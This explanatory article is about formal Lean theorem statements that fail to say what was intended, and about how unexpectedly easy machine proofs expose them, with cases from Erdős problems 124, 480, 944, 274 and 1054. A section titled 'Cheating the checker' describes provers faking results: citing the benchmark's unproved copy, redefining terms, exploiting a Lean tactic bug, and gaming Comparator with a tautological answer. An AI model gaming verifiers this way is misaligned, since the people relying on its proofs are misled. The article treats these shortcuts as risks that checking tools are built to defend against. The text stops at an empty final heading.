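# Unexpectedly easy machine proofs as a sign that a theorem was stated wrongly

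## How a correct proof can settle the wrong statement

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or, increasingly, an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program confirms that every step follows logically. It does not confirm that the theorem, as typed, means what its author intended. Since 2025, automated provers, which search for formal proofs on their own, have several times settled a supposedly hard problem with surprisingly little effort, and mathematicians who looked closer found that the formal version of the problem was wrong. Unexpectedly easy proofs have become a warning sign, and some projects now run provers on their own statements to look for them.

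### Lean, its kernel and its library

Most of these cases involve Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to The Lean Language Reference, its official manual. Hardly anybody starts from nothing in Lean. Users import Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics that held 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions by the count in Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*. A theorem in Lean looks like this:

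```
theorem add_swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := by
  sorry
```

Everything between the name and the `:=` is the formal statement: for all natural numbers a and b, a + b = b + a. The proof goes after the `:=`. Here it is missing, and the placeholder `sorry` lets Lean process the file anyway, with a warning. People publish open problems in this form, and a prover has to replace the `sorry` with a proof. Proofs mostly consist of tactics, small programs that build the logical steps. For example, `simp` simplifies expressions, and `decide` settles claims that a finite computation can check.

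Tactics can be long, complicated and buggy without doing any harm, because their output still has to pass the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks proofs. In Lean's logic, a statement is a "type" and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of the submitted object and compares it with the type the user declared. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that the kernel is deliberately small so that outsiders can write their own version and check the same proofs independently.

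That comparison does not involve the English sentence the theorem came from. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe the kernel as a trust boundary. It gives certainty that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to check the translation into Lean by other means. Lean can accept a statement as well formed even when the translation is unfaithful. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested an AI agent on translating 227 statements into Lean; 87.2% of its outputs compiled, but only 57.7% met the study's standard of faithfulness. The definitions a statement refers to are part of it, so Rothgang warns that a referee who receives a certified proof "would still need to review the definitions".

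### Two toy statements

A formal statement that does not capture the intended claim is called unfaithful, or a misformalization. Lean's arithmetic makes it easy to write one by accident. Its natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* gives 8 − 20 = 0 as an example. Division by 0 also returns 0 instead of an error, so 5 / 0 = 0.

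Take subtraction first. On paper, a − b + b = a holds for all numbers. In Lean the same line reads

```
theorem sub_add_back (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a := by
  sorry
```

and it is false. With a = 0 and b = 1, the subtraction gives 0, adding 1 gives 1, and 1 is not 0. If the subtraction moves into a hypothesis, the damage goes the other way. Consider "if a − b < 0, then a² + b² is prime". On paper that is wrong, since a = 1 and b = 3 give 10. In Lean it is a theorem, because no natural number is below 0, so the hypothesis never holds and there is nothing left to prove. *FormalRx* (2026), which classifies errors in machine-written Lean statements, notes that this truncation is especially easy to overlook inside an absolute value.

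Now division. Is there a rational number x with 1/x = 2x? On paper the equation means 2x² = 1, so x would have to be 1/√2 or its negative. Both are irrational, and the answer is no. In Lean the answer is yes:

```
theorem half_root : ∃ x : ℚ, 1 / x = 2 * x := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

The proof uses x = 0, which makes both sides 0, and `simp` finishes. Someone reading the equation on paper assumes that x is not 0 as soon as 1/x appears, but in Lean someone has to state that condition. If the same condition is left out of an equation of research interest, a prover may "solve" it in one line.

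Lean returns an arbitrary "junk value" for division by zero because this is simpler in practice than forbidding it. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) recounts that earlier versions of Lean required a proof that the denominator was nonzero at every division, which caused trouble whenever a user rewrote an expression. Theorems that involve junk values can look alarming. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* collects examples, including a Mathlib theorem that assigns a value to the Riemann zeta function at 1, where the function has a pole. But junk values can mislead a reader only when they enter the theorem's *statement*, including the definitions it uses. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only addition, powers and "not equal", so its meaning would be unaffected even if the proof divided by zero many times.

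### Weaker, false, vacuous or merely different

What an automated prover makes of an unfaithful statement depends on how the statement went wrong.

The formal statement may be weaker than intended, so that the intended claim implies it but not the reverse. The division example is weaker in this way, since any nonzero solution would also count as a solution in Lean. An extra hypothesis, a missing part of the conclusion, or quantifiers in the wrong order can also weaken a statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show an inequality problem whose Lean version omits the request to find when equality occurs. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the quantifier error with the extreme value theorem, by which a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. With the quantifiers reversed, the theorem becomes the claim that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least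 as large, which is proved by taking x = y. A strong prover finds a weakened statement easy to prove if the missing part was the hard part, but otherwise the statement can remain quite hard.

A formal statement may also be false although the intended claim is true. *The Faithfulness Gap* gives an example of this too, in which omitting the condition that the compact set is nonempty makes the theorem fail on the empty set, which has no point at which a value could be attained. *Beyond Compilation* reports a subtler one. Mathlib defines the inverse of a singular matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix met every condition that one Lean statement placed on a "matrix group", although it lacks the identity. Such statements are usually easy to refute by formally proving their negation, because the counterexample is an extreme case that a search tries early. But a prover that never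 attempts the negation simply fails, as it does on hard problems, so its failure doesn't reveal the defect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two provers on 20 benchmark problems with mechanically proven defects, and neither solved any. After the statements were repaired by hand, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

A vacuous statement, like the prime-number example above, has hypotheses that can never all hold. A definition can make a statement vacuous less visibly. An early version of the Formal Conjectures library, Google DeepMind's open collection of research problems stated in Lean, defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring *every* coefficient to be odd. Every coefficient above a polynomial's degree is 0, which is even, so no polynomial qualified, and any theorem that began "let f be a polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been vacuous. Vacuous statements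 tend to be easy to prove and are impossible to refute. Logically, they are an extreme case of the weaker statement, but they can be recognized because a prover can also derive the opposite conclusion from the same hypotheses.

The remaining possibility is a different problem of roughly similar difficulty, in which case the ease of proving or refuting it doesn't reveal the error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a linear algebra exercise about a map T from a finite-dimensional space V. It asks for a subspace U that meets the null space of T only in 0 and has the same image under T as all of V. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional", a condition they call essential, but the exercise holds without it. The axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, supplies a complement to the null space in any dimension, and that complement can serve as U. The formal statement is therefore a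 true theorem, but more general than the exercise, and no easy proof or refutation would have exposed the difference. This outcome is common. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes the library, reports an audit of 100 statements that found 14 unfaithful ones, half of which were shifted problems at least as hard as the originals.

### Where the error comes in

The same paper sorts six types of misformalization into three levels by origin. At the translation level, the informal text is accurate and explicit, but the formalizer mistranslates it. At the underspecified level, the text is accurate but omits something. At the source level, the text itself differs from what its author intended.

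| Level | Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parses the typed expression in an unexpected way, for instance because of a misplaced bracket. |
| Translation | Semantic | The formalizer overlooks how Lean represents a type or an operation, such as truncated subtraction. |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The formalizer picks a wrong quantifier or connective, or drops a hypothesis that the text states. |
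| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The text relies on a condition that specialists take for granted. |
| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as later texts repeated it, usually through a typo. |
| Source | Mathematical | The text contains a genuine mathematical error or omission. |

Most of the errors that contributors have fixed so far belong to the translation level. Errors further down the table are harder to repair for a Lean expert who does not know the field, because they can see a misplaced bracket in the code but not an unspoken convention. The levels overlap. The missing "nonempty" in the extreme value theorem looks like a translator's slip, but the English sentence did not contain the word either, so the omission could equally be called an implicit convention.

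The origin of an error is separate from its effect on the statement. Truncated subtraction, for example, is a semantic error whether it makes a statement false or vacuous. A maintainer who knows only that a prover refuted a statement therefore cannot tell whether to correct the Lean code or write to the problem's author.

### What "easy" can mean

An easy proof here means one that is much shorter, or takes much less work to find, than the problem's reputation suggests. People measure ease in several ways, which can give conflicting results.

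Proof length is the crudest measure of ease. A proof of a few lines is suspicious for a problem that has been open for decades, but line counts depend heavily on Mathlib: a deep result takes one line if the library already contains it. Compute is a somewhat better measure, at least when every system gets the same budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) allowed five AI systems up to $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each of 68 formal conjectures drawn from Paul Erdős's open problems. The best system resolved 3%, so a problem from the list that was resolved for a few dollars would deserve a second look. Cost also misleads in the other direction, since (as Adamczewski and Bloom point out) a prover may have to rebuild standard results that Mathlib lacks, and this can cost more than the argument itself. A flawed statement could therefore be expensive to prove and not look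 suspicious.

A proof that consists of a single standard tactic is a stronger sign that the theorem was stated wrongly. `simp` and `decide` do routine work, and neither should be able to solve a research problem.

The other two measures require examining the proof itself. One is whether the proof leaves hypotheses unused. If a theorem about prime numbers can be proved without assuming that the numbers are prime, then either the assumption was superfluous or the conclusion is too weak to need it. A superfluous assumption is harmless. For example, the short machine proof of Erdős problem 124 did not use a hypothesis that had entered the Lean statement by mistake. The other measure is whether the proof relies on a degenerate case such as 0, the empty set or a singular matrix. This is the most useful measure for repairing the statement, because it identifies the exact object for which the formal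 and intended claims differ.

### Cheating the checker is a different problem

In the cases so far, the proof is sound, but a prover can also produce something that only looks like a proof of the stated theorem. The simplest way is to assume the result. Lean lets users declare new axioms, and `sorry` works by adding one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that a prover can therefore "prove" a benchmark problem by citing the unproved copy in the benchmark's own file. Another way is to redefine a term the theorem depends on so that the theorem becomes trivial. Software bugs can also be responsible. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one tactic report success without a proof that had passed the kernel, and at least three claimed proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it.

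The best-known tool designed to block all this is *Comparator*, from the organization that develops Lean. It takes two files, a trusted one with the statement and an untrusted one with the proposed proof, and builds each in an isolated environment. It then checks that the theorem and every definition in its statement match across the two files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms (normally Lean's standard three), and that the kernel accepts the whole proof when it is rechecked from scratch.

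Comparator would accept the one-line proof that 1/x = 2x has a rational solution, because the statement matches the trusted copy, the proof uses no extra axioms, and the kernel accepts it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends Comparator as the gold standard, but one of the remaining assumptions it lists is that the trusted statement contains no human error.

According to Comparator's documentation, a solver can game a task that leaves a definition for it to fill in, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question. For example, a solver asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to "true" or to "false" may answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. This proof is logically valid, and the documentation requires an additional verifier, possibly a human, to check every such answer.

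## Erdős problem 124: a short proof of the easier of two versions

In one widely discussed case, the machine's proof was sound and answered a question Erdős had asked. But he had also asked a harder version, and the first announcement confused the two.

### The announcement and the correction

In late November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Erdős problem 124 to Aristotle, the company Harmonic's prover. The problem's number comes from erdosproblems.com, where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects the problems Erdős posed, and its statement in Lean came from Formal Conjectures. Aristotle found a proof within hours, without human help, and Lean accepted it. Vlad Tenev, one of Harmonic's founders, announced that Aristotle had solved a problem from a 1996 paper, and that the problem had been open for nearly 30 years.

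On 30 November, Nguyễn (2025) asked in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, whether the proof was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and prominent Lean user, replied that before anyone got excited, somebody who knew the Erdős problems had to confirm that the Lean statement was right, and somebody had to make sure that the literature didn't already contain a solution. He had not read the statement carefully but thought there was some issue with it.

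Bloom was puzzled at first, writing on the website's forum that the argument was simple enough for a mathematics competition, yet the 1996 paper had four strong authors who ought to have seen it. A proof this short would normally suggest an overlooked subtlety, Bloom wrote, but Bloom could not find one and Lean had checked the proof. Later in the same message, Bloom identified how the versions differ. The 1996 conjecture does not let you use the number 1, and it has an extra condition on common divisors. Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version.

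About three hours after Nguyễn's question, Bloom posted a fuller assessment in the thread. The proof was correct, and the Lean statement matched a problem that Erdős had posed in at least one source. But this was the easier of two versions, and the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one.

### The two versions

Both versions concern numbers whose digits in some base d are all 0 or 1. These numbers are the sums of distinct powers of d. For example, 10 is written as 101 in base 3, because 10 = 9 + 1.

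Erdős posed the easier version in two problem collections of 1997. Take finitely many different bases, all at least 3, and suppose that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large integer is then a sum of numbers, at most one from each base, where a number from base d is a sum of distinct powers of d (including 1). Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the library's documentation page for the problem, credits the solution to Alexeev using Aristotle.

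The harder version is older. In *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*, Burr, Erdös and colleagues (1996) conjectured which sets of powers have sums that include all sufficiently large integers. The bases must satisfy the same inequality, and no integer greater than 1 may divide all of them. For a chosen k of at least 1, only the powers dᵏ, dᵏ⁺¹ and so on may be used. Choosing k = 1 excludes only the number 1, the zeroth power of every base, and a larger k excludes more. The conjecture says that all sufficiently large integers remain sums for every k. In May 2026 Google DeepMind still listed this version only as a conjecture, apart from the bases 3, 4 and 7, which the 1996 paper had settled.

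Both versions have the same inequality because it is necessary in each, an observation the 1996 paper credits to Carl Pomerance. There are arbitrarily large powers x for which the next power of every other base lies just above x. For such an x, all the powers below x add up to roughly x times the sum of the fractions. If the fractions add up to less than 1, this total is below x − 1, so x − 1 cannot be written as a sum of the powers.

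### The easy proof

The easy version follows from a result that J. L. Brown published in 1961. MathWorld's *Brown's Criterion* states it for a list of positive integers in nondecreasing order, with repeats allowed. Suppose the list begins with 1, and each later term is at most one more than the sum of all the terms before it. Then every positive integer is a sum of terms from the list, with each term used at most once.

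This follows by a short induction. Suppose the terms so far add up to S, and their sums include every integer from 0 to S. This holds after the first term, where S = 1. Adding the next term t to each of these sums gives every integer from t to t + S. Since t is at most S + 1, there is no gap between the two ranges, so together they include every integer from 0 to S + t.

The proof applies this to the Erdős problem by merging the powers 1, d, d², … of all the bases into one list in order of size. The number 1 appears once for each base. Any sum of terms from this list splits into one sum of distinct powers for each base, as the problem requires, so it remains only to check Brown's condition.

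The 1s satisfy it. Let x be any later term, pick one of the bases d, and let q be the smallest power of d that is at least x. The powers of d below x are then 1, d, …, q/d, and their sum is

1 + d + … + q/d = (q − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Summed over all the bases, the terms below x total at least (x − 1) times the sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1). By assumption, the sum of those fractions is at least 1, so the terms below x total at least x − 1, which is Brown's condition. This completes the proof for every positive integer, whereas Erdős asked only about sufficiently large ones.

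The bases 3, 4 and 7 are a tight example, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 is exactly 1. The merged list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, 64, 81, 243.

| Next term | Power of | Sum of earlier terms | Brown's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| 9 | 3 | 17 | 18 |
| 16 | 4 | 26 | 27 |
| 27 | 3 | 42 | 43 |
| 49 | 7 | 69 | 70 |
| 64 | 4 | 118 | 119 |
| 81 | 3 | 182 | 183 |
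| 243 | 3 | 263 | 264 |

The powers of 3 below 243 sum to 121, the powers of 4 to 85 and the powers of 7 to 57. The total is 263, more than the 242 that the general argument guarantees. We can write 60 by taking 49, then 9, then two of the 1s. Grouped by base, this is 10 + 1 + 49, with digits 101 in base 3, 1 in base 4 and 100 in base 7.

The argument takes a few lines on paper but can take many more in Lean. *Erdős Problem 124 (Solved Variant)*, by cameronfreer, gives a separate Lean proof of the same version in about 1,100 lines. That proof also uses Brown's criterion and was written with the help of several language models. Buzzard called Aristotle's proof very short, but anyone who had seen only the longer file could have mistaken the easy version for a substantial theorem.

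### Where the proof fails without the number 1

If we keep the same three bases but exclude the number 1, so that k = 1, the list starts 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no sum gives 1 or 2. The question allows finitely many exceptions, but Brown's induction requires an unbroken range from 0 to S, the sum of the terms so far. That range now has holes at both ends, because reaching S − 1 or S − 2 would mean leaving out terms that add up to exactly 1 or 2. Each new term moves the upper holes further up, so a proof has to show that sums involving later terms fill all of them from some point on. For 3, 4 and 7 with k = 1 they do, and the largest integer that is not a sum is 581.

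The inequality in the proof also gets weaker. Without the 1s, the powers of d below x add up to (q − d)/(d − 1), and for the bases 3, 4 and 7 the guaranteed total drops from x − 1 to x − 4. With k = 2 it drops to x − 18. The shortfall does not matter when the next powers of the other bases lie well above x, because then the true total is larger than the guaranteed one. But when the fractions add up to exactly 1, a proof has to show that this keeps happening, which requires controlling how close powers of different bases can get to each other, a much deeper question than any in the easy proof.

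Common divisors also matter when 1 is excluded. The fractions for the bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 add up to about 1.05, so these bases satisfy the inequality. But all their powers from the first onwards are multiples of 3, and so are all sums of those powers. The claim is therefore false without 1, which is why the 1996 conjecture has the condition on common divisors. When 1 is allowed, the six 1s supply the remainders and the easy proof works unchanged.

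This condition is the hypothesis that Erdős left out in 1997. Terence Tao wrote on Mastodon that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and in two of them omitted a key hypothesis, which turned it into a consequence of Brown's criterion. But dropping a hypothesis makes a theorem claim more, so the omission alone cannot have made the problem easier to prove. Allowing the number 1 makes it easier. The missing hypothesis still shows that something had changed between the papers, because the later version is easy to settle whether or not 1 is allowed. Brown's criterion proves it if 1 is allowed, and the multiples of 3 refute it if 1 is excluded.

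### Other slips in the wording

The Lean file also contained the unintended hypothesis that, as *Formal Conjectures* notes, Aristotle's proof did not use. Alexeev described it in a forum post as a typo: the comment in the file required the fractions to add up to at least 1, but the Lean code required them to add up to exactly 1. The unintended hypothesis was therefore that the sum is at most 1.

The typo made the statement weaker. For example, the bases 3, 4 and 5 give 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 13/12, so the Lean version did not apply to them. Dropping a base does not help, since no selection of these fractions adds up to 1. But the proof uses the fractions only in its last step, where a sum of at least 1 is enough, so Alexeev could correct the statement and have Aristotle prove the corrected version too. If the proof had needed the exact equation, Aristotle would have settled only a special case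 of the easy version. Lean's routine warning about unused hypotheses would not have caught the typo, because a proof that needs only the inequality can still use the equation to get it.

The problem was easy because its statement followed the easier of two versions in Erdős's papers, not because of the typo. A reviewer trying to explain the short proof could have corrected the equals sign and stopped there, but the corrected statement would have been just as easy to prove.

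The informal versions also contained errors. cameronfreer pointed out that the inequality displayed on the website used the largest base in every fraction instead of each base in turn. As written, this condition can never hold. If there are r different bases, all at least 3, the largest is at least r + 2, so each of the r fractions is at most 1/(r + 1) and their sum is less than 1. A faithful copy of the formula in Lean would have been a vacuous statement, and a prover could have settled even the harder version in a few lines.

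The 1996 conjecture also has a gap, because it does not require the set of bases to be finite. Melfi showed in *On certain positive integer sequences* that the inequality is not necessary for infinite sets. The bases in his construction are p + 1 and all the numbers n²p, where p is a large prime. By an old theorem, every sufficiently large integer is a sum of distinct powers n²ᵏ, so sums of distinct kth powers of the numbers n²p include every large multiple of pᵏ. Infinitely many powers of p + 1 leave remainder 1 on division by pᵏ, and adding enough of these reaches the integers between the multiples. Yet the sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1) can be made as small as one likes by choosing p large enough. Ronald Graham, who co-wrote the 1996 paper, told Melfi that the set was meant to be finite, and the current Lean statements include that condition.

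### The argument over what a short proof shows

Eight minutes after raising doubts about the Lean statement, Buzzard added that the proof was very short. Buzzard argued that most interesting problems in mathematics are unlikely to have very short solutions, and cited a theorem of logic that for every number B there is a provable statement whose shortest proof is B times as long as the statement. If the theorem were false, one could decide whether any statement is provable by searching all proofs up to a fixed multiple of its length, but logicians have shown that no procedure can decide this.

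James Hanson objected that Buzzard's conclusion did not follow from the theorem. The theorem shows that some statements have only long proofs, but the known examples are artificial, and Buzzard himself would probably call them unnatural in another setting. Nothing guarantees that interesting theorems can be arbitrarily hard to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem might even have an elementary three-page proof that everybody has missed. Hanson compared this to Go, where strong computer players changed how people open the game because humans had long overlooked better moves.

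Hanson is right about the theorem, which does not establish how many of the problems mathematicians care about have short proofs. Without it, Buzzard's argument rests on a judgement from experience that well-known problems rarely follow from a textbook result in a few lines. That judgement is reasonable, and even while making the objection, Hanson allowed that it was "pretty reasonable to guess" that somebody had written the statement down wrong.

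Some days later, Timothy Chow added that length is not the main reason problems are hard. Mathematicians found the enormous proof of the classification of finite simple groups, while many conjectures presumably have much shorter proofs that nobody has discovered. Even in technical fields, papers sometimes solve a difficult problem with a short, ingenious argument from standard tools. On this view, if many people have tried those tools on a problem and failed, a short proof is little evidence of how hard the problem was unless the proof is also routine. The proof of problem 124 is both short and routine, since checking Brown's condition is the obvious thing to try once one thinks of the criterion.

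Bloom's explanation was that a problem can stay open for 30 years because nobody has seriously worked on it, which could account for an easy proof even without a mistake. Bloom had typed this one into the website and moved on, and doubted that many people had seriously tried it. The 1997 collections were fairly obscure. The easy version might also have appeared in a competition, and Aristotle's training data might have contained a solution. Two days later, after Aristotle had solved another Erdős problem, number 481, Bloom placed both at the easy end of a list that varies widely in difficulty.

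A short proof is weaker evidence of a wrong statement when the problem has been neglected, because a neglected problem can be stated correctly and still have a short proof. Problem 124 was neglected and also had an easier version in circulation, and either fact would have been enough to explain its short proof. Only comparing the 1996 paper with the later collections revealed the easier version.

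Tao put problem 124 in a separate category of problems within easy reach of automated tools, those that a technical flaw in their description makes "unexpectedly easy to resolve". Whether it belongs there depends on what Erdős meant in 1997. Bloom considered it possible that Erdős had the harder version in mind, knew the easy argument and miswrote the question, but called this pure speculation. Bloom also pointed out weak evidence against it: if the 1996 authors had known that allowing 1 makes the problem easy, they would probably have said so in their paper, which doesn't mention it. If they did not know, Erdős may have meant to ask the easy version, exactly as it appears in the later collections, and overlooked its answer.

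Joseph Myers, another participant in Nguyễn's thread, took the episode as evidence that "unsolved" covers several different situations. Some problems have a forgotten solution in the literature, some follow almost immediately from a known theorem, and some have received little attention. Others are much easier as literally worded than as intended, and rewording them can rule out the easy argument. Myers suggested running an AI system on everything in Formal Conjectures and reporting every success, every failure and every statement found to be misformalized.

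## Erdős problem 480 and other slips in translation

When Harmonic's prover Aristotle proved problem 124, it answered a question that Erdős had asked at least once. Aristotle also produced a proof for Erdős problem 480, but the Lean statement of that problem was wrong. The mathematical physicist John Baez, correcting an earlier post about which Erdős problems AI had solved, wrote on Mastodon that Aristotle had found a trivial proof "by exploiting a formalization error".

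### Problem 480: a gap confused with a position

The problem concerns an infinite sequence x₁, x₂, … of numbers between 0 and 1. Some terms must lie close together, and Newman conjectured how close. Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #480*, which copies the wording of erdosproblems.com as of January 2026, gives the question as whether

inf_n liminf_{m→∞} n · |x_{m+n} − x_m| ≤ 1/√5 ≈ 0.447.

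Here m is a position in the sequence and n is the gap between two terms. Multiplying by n means terms further apart in the sequence have to be closer in value. Roughly speaking, two neighbours count if they are within 0.447 of each other, but two terms 100 places apart must be within about 0.0045.

The inequality is easy to prove with 1 in place of 0.447, because among any N + 1 consecutive terms, two lie within 1/N of each other, and their positions differ by at most N. Lowering the constant to 0.447 is hard. Fan Chung and Ronald Graham did it in 1984, and reached about 0.394, the best possible constant. So problem 480 had already been solved when Aristotle attempted it, but a trivial proof was still unexpected.

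Baez does not say what the error was, so it remains unclear which loophole Aristotle used. But the statement in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 480*, the library's documentation page, contains an error that would be enough. In slightly simplified notation, it reads

```
∀ x : ℕ → ℝ, (∀ n, x n ∈ Set.Icc 0 1) →
  {(m, n) : ℕ × ℕ | m ≠ 0 ∧ |x (m + n) - x n| ≤ 1 / (√5 * n)}.Infinite
```

This means that infinitely many pairs (m, n) with m ≠ 0 satisfy the inequality. But the code subtracts `x n` where it should subtract `x m`. As a result, n is the position of the earlier term instead of the gap, and the gap has no effect on how close the two terms must be. Term 100, for example, now only has to be within 0.0045 of at least one of the infinitely many later terms. The English comment beside the code has the same wrong subscript, so the formalizer may have copied the slip.

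The faulty version has a short proof. Suppose only finitely many pairs satisfied the inequality. Then from some position N onwards, every term xₙ would be more than 1/(√5 n) away from all later terms. Intervals of length 1/(√5 n) centred on these xₙ would not overlap, because each reaches only half its length towards any other. They would all fit between −1 and 2, but their total length would be 1/√5 times the infinite sum 1/N + 1/(N + 1) + …, which diverges, so this is a contradiction.

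The same argument works with any positive number in place of 1/√5. Newman's conjecture is about that constant, so an argument that does not depend on its value cannot prove the conjecture.

A corrected statement needs two changes:

```
∀ x : ℕ → ℝ, (∀ n, x n ∈ Set.Icc 0 1) →
  {(m, n) : ℕ × ℕ | n ≠ 0 ∧ |x (m + n) - x m| ≤ 1 / (√5 * n)}.Infinite
```

Correcting only the subscript would open a new loophole. When n = 0, the left side is |x m − x m| = 0, and the right side is a division by zero, which Lean also evaluates to 0. Every pair (m, 0) would then satisfy the inequality, and infinitely many of these pairs would also meet the old condition m ≠ 0. The documentation page also states Chung and Graham's sharper theorem, with the right subscript. The case n = 0 causes no problem there because that inequality is strict and 0 < 0 is false.

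The corrected version counts pairs instead of taking a lower limit, but this does not make an easy proof possible again. If only finitely many pairs qualified, removing the start of the sequence would leave a sequence in which none did. Chung and Graham (2016) found that, for a closely related measure of how evenly a sequence is spread, the same bounds hold with or without the limit. They also explain that the gap matters because any run of n consecutive terms has to be as well dispersed as the first n.

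### Two definitions that excluded too much

Contributors to Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 misformalizations, some of which provers exposed, and *Formal Conjectures* prints several of them next to their corrections. One is the definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients, which no polynomial satisfied:

```
-- before
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
-- after
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

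The first version makes a theorem vacuous when used as a hypothesis. (Contradictory hypotheses also turned up in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems.) If a problem instead asks whether there is a polynomial with odd coefficients and some further property, a prover can refute the existence claim by pointing to the coefficient just above the degree, which is 0 and therefore even. The corrected version requires only the coefficients up to the degree to be odd. It still excludes the zero polynomial, as it should, because Mathlib gives that polynomial degree 0 and its coefficient there is even.

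The second definition concerns groups. Choose finitely many elements that generate a group, and count how many elements are products of at most n generators and their inverses. If this count stays below C · nᵈ for some constants C and d, the group has polynomial growth. The integers, generated by 1, are an example. The count is 2n + 1, for the numbers from −n to n, and this is at most 3n for every positive n. The first Lean definition required the bound for n = 0 as well:

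```
-- before
∀ n : ℕ, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d
-- after
∀ n > 0, (GrowthFunction S n : ℝ) ≤ C * (n : ℝ) ^ d
```

At n = 0 the count is 1, since the empty product gives the identity element, but C · 0ᵈ is 0 whenever d is at least 1, so the bound can hold only if d = 0. Lean sets 0⁰ = 1, so the bound is then the constant C. A group whose count never exceeds a constant is finite, so the definition of polynomial growth was equivalent to finiteness.

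This would make a famous theorem of Mikhail Gromov false. The theorem says that a finitely generated group has polynomial growth exactly when it has a nilpotent subgroup of finite index. (Nilpotent groups generalize commutative ones.) The hard direction is to show that every group with polynomial growth has such a subgroup. Under the faulty definition this takes one line, because the group must be finite, so the subgroup containing only the identity will do. The easier direction becomes false, with the integers as a counterexample. A prover that attempted both directions would therefore quickly prove the hard one and refute the easy one.

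### Quantifiers and brackets in the wrong place

Other slips were in the statements themselves. Erdős problem 944 is about colouring the vertices of a graph so that no edge joins two of the same colour. The chromatic number is the smallest number of colours that suffices. For every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, the problem asks for a graph with chromatic number k where deleting any one vertex lowers this number, but deleting r edges or fewer never does. The Lean code calls this property `IsErdos944`:

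```
-- before
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r
-- after
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (V : Type u) (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r
```

`V` is the set of vertices. In the first version it was declared elsewhere in the file, and Lean treats such a variable as if the theorem began "for every `V`". The theorem therefore required a suitable graph on every set of vertices, instead of on at least one. This is false when `V` has a single point, because the only graph on it has chromatic number 1.

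The library at that time had the prover fill in the answer to such a question, true or false, along with the proof. The claim fails when V has only one point, which rules out "true". A prover could also have proved "false", which requires showing that the claim fails on every V. On a finite V, it fails when k exceeds the number of vertices. On an infinite V, by a theorem of Nicolaas de Bruijn and Erdős, a graph with chromatic number k has a finite part that already needs k colours, so deleting a vertex outside that part leaves the chromatic number unchanged. The prover would have validly proved "false" for a question that the library listed as open, without looking for a graph of the kind Erdős meant.

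The Lean version of problem 274 combined a similar slip with a second one, so neither "yes" nor "no" was a correct answer. Erdős asked whether some group can be divided into two or more cosets (shifted copies of subgroups) that all have different sizes. The Lean version used Mathlib's notion of a partition but applied it to subgroups, where the parts only have to *generate* the group together, not cover it. The cyclic group of order 6 meets this condition because its subgroups of order 2 and 3 have different sizes and generate the group, although they contain only four of its six elements. But the statement also fixed the group in advance, as problem 944 had fixed the vertices, and the group of order 2 has no such pair of subgroups. The answer "yes" therefore fails for the group of order 2, and "no" fails for the cyclic group of order 6. A prover could refute both answers but prove neither,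 so one that attempted only proofs would have reported nothing unusual.

The error in problem 1054 is a single bracket. For a number n, let f(n) be the smallest m such that n is the sum of the first few divisors of m. For example, f(12) = 6, because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12 and no smaller number works. The question is whether f(n)/n gets arbitrarily large, or in symbols, whether its limsup is infinite (`⊤` in Lean):

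```
-- before
atTop.limsup (fun n => (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤)
-- after
atTop.limsup (fun n => (f n : EReal) / n) = ⊤
```

In the first line, the comparison with infinity happens inside the bracket, separately for each n, and produces a sequence of truth values. Lean accepts the limsup of such a sequence because Mathlib orders truth values, with false below true, and the limsup is then true when infinitely many entries are. So the line means that f(n)/n *equals* infinity for infinitely many n. For positive n this is a ratio of two whole numbers and never infinite, so a prover can answer "no" almost immediately. The two lines differ only in where one bracket closes, which makes the error hard to spot by reading.

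### Shortcuts in the way a question is posed

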